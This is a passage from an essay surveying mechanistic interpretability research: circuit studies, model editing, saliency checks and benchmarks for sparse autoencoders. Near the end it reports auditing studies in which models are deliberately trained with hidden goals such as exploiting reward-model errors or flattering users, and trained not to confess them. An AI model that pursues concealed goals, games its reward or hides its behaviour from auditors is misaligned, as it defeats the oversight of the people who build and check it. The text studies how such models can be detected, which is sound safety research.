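In 2022, when researchers published the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, which had about 1,400 times as many parameters. Researchers outside the AI companies have since moved on to considerably larger models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined how twelve models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families count the characters in a word. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. But they all dated from 2024 and were still small by commercial standards.

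The gap has narrowed, but mostly for researchers inside the companies, who have access to closed models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report that an Anthropic method has found circuits for various behaviours in production models. They also say that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that it needs a separate analysis for each prompt to give clean results.

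How much the gap matters depends on whether findings carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field has no clear principles for deciding which other models share a circuit found in GPT-2. He tested a simple case, attention heads that attend to the previous token, by tracking them through training in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size.

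Such heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. They appeared somewhat earlier and became more specialised in the larger models. Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing. These findings are encouraging for research on small models, but all of Trott's models had similar designs and the same training data. He also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

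### Accuracy and interpretability

Much early interpretability research used models that people could read, such as decision trees or weighted sums of a few variables. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the rise of large neural networks made it more important to ask why a model had made a particular decision. Researchers usually answered this question with post-hoc explanations. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) gives the usual reason, which is that many practitioners were reluctant to give up the accuracy of an opaque model and preferred to construct an explanation afterwards.

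This reasoning assumes that readable models are less accurate. DARPA's call for proposals on explainable AI contained a chart of this supposed trade-off, with opaque, accurate methods at one end and readable, inaccurate ones at the other. Rudin (2018) objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

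Her experience came partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark cannot measure this kind of gain because it keeps the dataset fixed.

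Rudin also gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

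Rudin also argued that a post-hoc explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model produces them. For example, a model might use age and criminal record but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the available data, a second model could use race to approximate the first model's predictions. A defendant given an explanation based on the second model would wrongly be told that the prediction depended on race.

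She thought many researchers had not even tried to build a readable model because they believed in the trade-off. They were trained in deep learning, and the standard software offered little help with anything else. This is a direct claim that the pursuit of accuracy influenced the choice of methods, though it rests on her experience rather than a count. She also blamed profit, because a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish three rules that anyone can apply for free.

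Rudin's best cases involve tables of meaningful variables, but a language model does not start with such a table. She accepted that deep learning had major advantages in image recognition, but thought designers could build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. A later paper she co-wrote, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), still found no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But it acknowledged that requiring a model to be sparse (to use few variables or connections) almost always reduces accuracy, particularly when the model is extremely small.

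### Testing saliency maps

By 2018 researchers had many ways to make saliency maps, the usual post-hoc explanations for image classifiers, and often judged the maps by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simple tests. Moritz Hardt, a co-author, later wrote the defence of benchmarks.

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels, then compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

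The basic gradient method passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the last of the network's image-filtering layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomised, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With some other methods, the shape of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, so someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed that the map had changed which pixels it marked as counting for or against the classification.

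*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. The paper adds that nobody knows what the correct map should be. The case against Guided Backpropagation is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2018, but a plausible map is still poor evidence that an explanation is right.

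Unreliable saliency methods spread while researchers had no agreed way to measure them, and an easy-to-run quantitative test exposed the problem. The episode complicates simple complaints about the pursuit of scores.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers continued to build interpretability into their models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps and tests these maps with the 2018 randomisation check. Gao's team at OpenAI tried something more ambitious with language models.

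The team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, each of which required choosing between two continuations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same average loss.

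One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The complete circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. Both their readable model and ordinary dense models of similar ability made this mistake.

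Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

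With present methods, this trade-off exists for language models. A laboratory that wanted a useful product would reject a hundredfold increase in cost even without public leaderboards. One of the companies most committed to scaling nonetheless funded this research. The team also trained connections between sparse and dense models, hoping to use the readable sparse model to explain the ordinary dense one. The results were promising but preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

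### The indirect-object circuit

The behaviours that researchers chose to explain also had to be manageable. A well-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated many such sentences from 15 templates. They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and give the other.

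Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The team measured the average difference between the logits of the two names:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})\right]$$

A difference between logits is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Its average probability was only 49%, since such a sentence can continue in other ways, but the metric compares only the two names. This makes it a sensitive measure of how much each component contributes to the choice between them.

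To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced an attention head's activation with one from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change travel only along chosen paths, and measured how much $F$ moved. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
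- S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, provide a second way to detect the repeated name. The sixth group makes the right answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. The seventh consists of backup heads: when the researchers switched off all the name-mover heads, $F$ fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying.

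The team tested the circuit by replacing the activations of all the other heads with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, but a simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads did about as well, so this test could not show that the account was complete. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should perform similarly if the circuit is complete. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. They also left the feed-forward blocks unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they switched off all the blocks after the first layer.

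Wang and colleagues' account predicted a weakness. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, mentioning Mary a second time should make errors more likely. In sentences like this, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

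Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly because earlier findings were available for comparison. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads when asked, but wrongly attributes the discovery to Anthropic rather than to Wang's team, most of whom worked at Redwood Research.

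Like a benchmark, the task has a set of examples, a right answer for each and a numerical score. The resemblance doesn't show that benchmark culture shaped the task, because any causal experiment needs a measurable outcome. Wang and colleagues compared their approach to biologists' use of model organisms, in which detailed study of one convenient species leads to discoveries about others.

### What one-token tasks leave out

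The indirect-object circuit explains how a model chooses one token. A model solving a hard mathematical problem may write thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones. An agent also reacts to files, web pages and the results of its own actions. Many next steps may be acceptable, so there is often no single wrong answer whose score can be subtracted from that of the right one. Even a perfect account of each token might not explain why an agent adopted a bad plan an hour earlier.

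Researchers had good reasons to start small. Gao and colleagues expect their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, and they acknowledge that capable models may work in ways that can't be described simply. Some researchers have studied harder or more practical subjects. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* examines counting errors, and Anthropic traced varied behaviours in its production models. But the best-understood circuits are still mostly those for short tasks with clear answers.

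Convenience also influenced research on grammar. Graichen and colleagues found that most studies dealt with formal features such as parts of speech and subject-verb agreement, which existing tools can easily identify, especially in English. Topics that also involve meaning, such as negation and what a pronoun refers to, received much less attention. Only 42 of the 337 articles used a benchmark, so the questions were narrow even where benchmarks had little direct role.

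### Editing facts

Researchers often justified studying models' internals by the improvements it might bring. One of the most attractive was model editing, which changes a fact a model has learned without retraining the model. ROME, a 2022 method, combined a technique for finding where a fact is stored with a way of rewriting it, and set a new state of the art.

The technique for finding facts is called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and see how far the answer recovers:

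$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, some layers restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. The average effect was greatest in the earlier layers, so ROME edits a feed-forward block there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Edits at the usual layer achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, but edits at almost every other layer they tried achieved more than 96%, regardless of where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing was more informative in a variant of the task designed to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still predicted success much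 better.

Knowing where a fact was stored did not explain why editing worked. Interpretability research may have helped more through the idea that a feed-forward block acts as a memory linking keys to values. ROME's designers used this idea to calculate the change to the weights, and Hase and colleagues did not refute it.

The edits also worked less well than their scores suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token as it answered, and had cut off its output at that answer's length. Success rates in these tests were about 96%. When the team instead asked ordinary questions and let a Llama 2 model answer freely, the average success rate for six methods was 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in a row, it fell to about 10%.

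On this more realistic test, a form of fine-tuning scored 61.1% and ROME, a method inspired by research on mechanisms, scored 58.5%. With the newer Llama 3, ROME led by 69.1% to 56.0%. ROME could therefore compete with simple fine-tuning, but it had no consistent advantage.

### Designs inspired by induction heads

Sharkey and colleagues include better network design among the practical goals of mechanistic interpretability. The clearest example involves induction heads. In 2022 Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues investigated why state-space models, an alternative to transformers that handles long texts with less computation, were worse at language. They tested existing state-space models on small artificial tasks, including one adapted from the work on induction heads, in which a model must recall the token that followed an earlier one. The models did badly, so the team designed a new layer,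 H3, to store tokens and compare them with later ones. H3 came close to a transformer's performance, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than a transformer. Albert Gu and Dao used a similar induction task to test Mamba, a state-space design they introduced in 2023.

Research on internals helped the designers by identifying an ability that a good language model needs. They then built what was in effect a small benchmark for that ability. It did not check for the two-head mechanism, so a model could pass by copying the right token in some other way.

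### Training and linguistics

Most studies examine finished models, the kind that companies release and leaderboards rank. Among the 140 articles that Graichen and colleagues classed as mechanistic, analysis after training was clearly the most common approach, though a fair number followed models during training. Such work requires saved copies from earlier stages, which developers often do not publish. When they do, the work can take little computing power; Trott, for example, ran his Pythia experiments on a laptop. Saphra and Wiegreffe still describe training dynamics as a characteristic interest of the mechanistic community.

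The same community has paid less attention to linguistics, which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a niche but growing topic there. Mosbach and colleagues counted 121 ACL and EMNLP papers on syntax, 106 on linguistic theory and psycholinguistics, 477 in the interpretability track, and 594 on machine translation and multilingual systems. Some of the interpretability papers also dealt with grammar, so these figures don't show the total amount of linguistic work. They suggest that a linguist who studied language models would have found a larger audience by presenting the work as interpretability.

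Benchmark scores do not explain every change in what researchers did. Belinkov published an influential criticism of probing in 2022, and the number of probing studies of BERT-like models in Graichen's collection fell from 27 that year to 11 the next. The move to newer models may explain some of the fall, but Graichen and colleagues think growing awareness of probing's weaknesses also contributed.

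## Benchmarks for interpretability itself

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, so researchers cannot check sparse autoencoders against correct answers the way they checked image classifiers against ImageNet's labels. When sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, researchers instead compared them by quantities they could compute without such a list. Papers on new designs soon included graphs showing that these designs beat earlier ones on those quantities, much as image recognition papers had included tables of accuracy.

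In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted several habits of the wider field. They presented a state-of-the-art training recipe, fitted scaling laws to autoencoders of different sizes, and trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. But they wrote that better scores on the standard measures were not the ultimate objective, and proposed new measures.

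### Reconstruction, sparsity and loss recovered

For an activation vector $x$, a basic sparse autoencoder produces a list of feature strengths $h$ and an approximation $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the approximation. The second adds up the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum. Researchers usually report sparsity as $L_0$, the average number of features active on a token. A typical autoencoder has tens of thousands of features and an $L_0$ between 20 and 200. By these measures, one autoencoder is better than another if its error is smaller at the same $L_0$.

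A squared distance doesn't show whether the language model could still work with the approximation. So researchers also run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure its loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{autoencoder}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zeroed}}$ is the loss when every number in $x$ is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeros scores 0%.

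In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0. With the autoencoder's approximation the loss is 3.35, and with zeros it is 10. The share recovered is

$$\frac{10 - 3.35}{10 - 3.0} = \frac{6.65}{7} = 95\%$$

The weak baseline makes this score look like a nearly complete account of the activations. A loss of 10 is equivalent to choosing among about 22,000 equally likely tokens, so the model with zeroed activations predicts almost nothing, and almost any sensible approximation scores well by comparison. If the baseline were instead a cruder approximation of the activations that gave a loss of 5, the same autoencoder would score 82.5%.

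The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives another way to read the rise from 3.0 to 3.35. A model with the higher loss would have

$$\left(\frac{3.0}{3.35}\right)^{1/0.076} \approx 0.23$$

times as many parameters. The autoencoder that "recovers 95%" therefore does as much damage to the model's predictions as shrinking it to about a quarter of its size. A companion law for computing power, with an exponent of about 0.050, puts the damaged model at roughly 11% of the original's training compute.

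By the standard formula, OpenAI's largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. But when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Gao and colleagues thought the second figure was a more natural measure, because the standard formula uses zeroed activations as its baseline, and zeroing them does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score highly.

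The compute figure may sound worse than it is, because the last small reductions in loss take the most compute, and an autoencoder could miss them while capturing most common patterns. Neither figure shows which predictions got worse. The autoencoder could be missing only trivial details, or its omissions could include the rare behaviour that an auditor is looking for. A high score also doesn't show that a person can understand the features.

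### When a better score means a worse explanation

An autoencoder can activate only a few features at a time without any of them standing for a single concept. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely large autoencoder that activates only one feature at a time. It could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by having a separate feature for each one, but those features would not show what different vectors have in common.

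A milder version, called feature absorption, happens in practice. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, and the word "pig" activates both. If the pig feature also encodes the fact that a pig is a mammal, the mammal feature can come to mean "mammal, except pigs". The reconstruction is as good as before with one fewer active feature, so the score improves. But anyone who uses the mammal feature to find mammals will miss the pigs, and its label doesn't show the exception. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

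*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such problems matter. The researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight measures, including absorption. For another measure, they trained a classifier to recognise people's professions, but it also picked up on gender. They then switched off a few features connected with gender. If these features isolate gender cleanly, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. A third measure tests whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that Parisians speak French.

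The Matryoshka autoencoder, a design that learns broad and narrow features together, did slightly worse than the leaders on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. But it did best on five of the eight measures in the range of sparsity that researchers normally use, so a researcher who looked only at the trade-off would have chosen a different design. Enlarging the autoencoders from about 4,000 features to 65,000 also had mixed effects. It generally improved reconstruction and the interpretability scores of individual features, but it worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka one.

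Hardt defended ImageNet by citing the finding that models keep their ranking when the dataset changes, but autoencoders did not reliably keep their ranking when the measure changed. Even on the same measure, the Matryoshka design's advantage in separating gender from profession disappeared in the smaller of the two language models, perhaps because that model represents such concepts too weakly for a fair test. Hardt's argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to interpretability benchmarks. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine their eight measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

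Interpretability methods are hard to benchmark partly because people want different things from them. They may want a correct description of what the network computes, help understanding or investigating a model, or good performance on a task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For instance, a probe may detect harmful requests almost perfectly without explaining how the model handles them.

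### Fidelity to the network

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly measures fidelity. It has two public leaderboards and a private test set. Its four tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The team chose the first two because they were already well studied and the other two because they were not, warning that work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". GPT-2 small, the field's standard model, illustrates the danger. It could be used for only one of the four tasks, because it completes 92% of the indirect-object sentences correctly but gets 10% or less on everything else.

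On the first leaderboard, entrants try to find circuits. The benchmark keeps a proposed circuit $C$ running normally and replaces the rest of the network's activations with those from a different input. Faithfulness is then

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a difference between two answers' logits, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. The formula has the same form as loss recovered. But a single high value could come from a circuit that includes nearly the whole network, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the average distance between $f$ and 1. Zero is perfect, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7.

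The best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the indirect-object task in each of four language models, while the best score on the harder science questions was 0.18. Methods that use gradients to estimate the importance of all the connections at once generally did best. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress.

They also trained a model to contain a circuit they already knew, so they could check each method's answer directly. They measured success by AUROC, here the probability that a method ranks a connection from the real circuit above one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best method reached 0.81. The faster methods approximate a slow procedure that tests every connection individually. That procedure was the best method on GPT-2 small, but it scored only 0.28 on this model. The team suggests that it used too few examples,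 and that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

The second leaderboard is for methods that locate a particular variable in the activations. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might store the fact that it has to carry a one. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a method has found the features that store whether to carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

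In Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, such swaps gave the predicted answer 54% of the time with a method that learns features from examples of the variable, 47% with ordinary neurons and 38% with autoencoder features. In Gemma 2, all three scored between 31% and 33%. The autoencoders did no better than neurons, which are the fairer comparison because the first method is trained to find the variable. This seems to conflict with SAEBench, where single autoencoder features detected concepts much better than single neurons. The results probably differ because Mueller's test lets a method select many neurons at once, which removes much of the benefit of capturing a concept in a single feature.

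The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a contest on the benchmark in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved the circuit scores by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. A combination of networks had also topped the MNIST leaderboard in 1999. Combining methods can be sensible engineering, but it may raise a score without showing anything new about how the network works. On the second leaderboard, more flexible, non-linear mappings from activations to variables raised scores substantially. The more flexible the mapping, the harder it is to tell how much of the structure comes from the network rather than the mapping.

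### Performance on a task

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting and steering towards concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. In the detection test, a method had to distinguish machine-written texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

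In the steering test, the method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that only repeated "Golden Gate Bridge" would score zero overall because it ignored the instruction.

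One simple rival, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-})$$

Researchers can then use the direction $w$ for both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method, ReFT-r1, that learns a direction for both purposes from labelled examples.

| Method | Detection (AUROC, at most 1) | Steering (at most 2) |
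|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting here means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or instructing the model to include it. On average, no method that acted on the activations came close to prompting at steering. The autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from published descriptions of their own features.

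Those descriptions explain part of the failure. An automated process generated them, and it tends to capture particular words and miss broader ideas. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and used labelled texts to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering did not improve. Linear probes show the same gap, with nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores.

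In the last row of the table, a program that only counted words, without looking at the model's activations, easily beat the ordinary autoencoders at detection and nearly matched the improved ones. The vocabulary of the machine-written texts evidently revealed the concepts. A high detection score in AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a method has found something inside the model, but the steering test doesn't have this problem.

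*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings and labels from Stack Exchange forums to steer Gemma 2 9B. The ranking may therefore depend on how researchers choose features and concepts, which would limit AxBench's 2025 result without showing that autoencoders are generally better.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on attempts at a task with an obvious use, detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets with different jailbreaks. They expected autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar examples, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be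 less likely to depend on accidental patterns in its training data than one that can use every number in the activations.

An ordinary linear probe generalized better than probes built on autoencoder features. Its AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did not fit the training examples well. Probes that used about 20 features did, but they performed noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

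The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On the new data, their AUROC was up to 0.048 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had discarded information that mattered for the task, a loss that a good average score can hide.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One feature responded to question marks, which led them to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this before the comparison also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found autoencoders promising for spotting such flaws, but then got similar results with simpler methods. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to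 performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, as part of a wider change of strategy. They did not consider their experiment conclusive on its own, because harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal autoencoder could lose to a probe. They were more troubled by how rarely anyone had found a task on which autoencoders beat good baselines.

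The negative results are not fully independent of one another. Nanda worked on SAEBench, Kantamneni's study and DeepMind's study, and both AxBench and DeepMind's study used autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection. But DeepMind had built that collection at great expense, so its researchers would have had good reason to want a positive result.

### Usefulness to an investigator

Testing whether a method helps people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use automated interpretability instead. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. The same model or another then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the description is scored on the accuracy of those predictions.

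Tests that score descriptions of features can reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier version of the test gave the description "stop" a high score, although many uses of the word did not activate the feature. Average scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features each detect one rare pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do nearly all of the reconstruction. Its average feature would be easy to explain, but looking at the features active on an ordinary sentence would reveal very little. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

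In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test closer to an investigator's real job. They trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scores its answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

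This auditing game tested discovery, since the teams did not know in advance what they were looking for. It couldn't show that autoencoders were necessary, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline for the autoencoders. One model and four teams were also too few to rank the tools reliably.

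In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. Combining each of these with two methods of training the models not to confess produced 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each set of tools.

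The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue, which required no access to the target's activations. Autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Tools that used activations helped more on some of the models trained on documents, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%.

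These scores measure the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent ignored, failed to separate from noise or could not turn into a correct guess. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable agent or an experienced person might use the same evidence better.

Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In AuditBench, models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, although the behaviours were the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly reports that how well interpretability methods work on models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how researchers trained the models. A tool's ranking could therefore partly reflect the benchmark designers' choice of training method. *Pando* (2026) also concerns models that won't explain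 their behaviour, which makes it harder for a tool to succeed just by getting the model to describe it.

### The dispute over scores

The best argument for these benchmarks is the research on autoencoders that was done without them. From 2023 onwards, researchers worked heavily on autoencoders because the features looked plausible and the curves were improving. Comparisons with simple baselines then exposed serious weaknesses within a few months. Smith and colleagues, who had done some of this work themselves, concluded that the field had probably devoted too much effort to the method. As with saliency maps, researchers had easily persuaded themselves with examples that looked right, and comparison with a good baseline was an effective way to correct this.

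But the improving curves also plotted scores. Most changes to the original autoencoder aimed at a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This was a small version of the narrowing that Koch and Peterson describe in AI as a whole. Smith and colleagues wanted future work to do much less of this and to focus on understanding particular flaws. Researchers noticed the problem fairly quickly, largely by building other tests.

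The newer tests can narrow research too. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important". Karvonen and colleagues required every measure in SAEBench to be automatic, reproducible and fast enough for the whole set to run in an hour or two per autoencoder. These requirements are reasonable, but they rule out asking a person to spend a week studying a model and report what they learned. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss insights that come from studying features by hand.

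The hardest disagreement to settle is about how well methods find concepts that nobody has thought of. Probes and difference in means need labelled examples of a concept to find it, but autoencoders don't, and many researchers valued them because they might reveal something unexpected. A test with known answers mostly measures how well a method finds what the test's designers already had in mind, so it favours methods that learn from labelled examples. This is a fair objection to judging autoencoders in general by AxBench or the harmful-request experiment, though it would be more persuasive if autoencoders had done better in AuditBench, where the agent did not know the answer.

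By 2026 researchers were examining the benchmarks themselves, in papers such as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) deals with structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate automated interpretability, which can allow a method to score an explanation without using its content. Familiar tasks are also risky because an AI agent may have learned the answer in training. Published papers describe the indirect-object circuit in detail, so an agent asked to find it might repeat their findings without examining the network.

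## Usefulness for safety as a new standard

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully explain how neural networks work, and would judge its research by progress on problems in AI safety. A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder with a small reconstruction error doesn't count as progress until somebody can use it, for instance to catch a model lying. Both teams had practical reasons for the change, but a standard based on results can favour methods that work over those that explain how models work, much as benchmark scores did. Researchers disagree about how serious this danger is.

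### Why companies want to see inside their models

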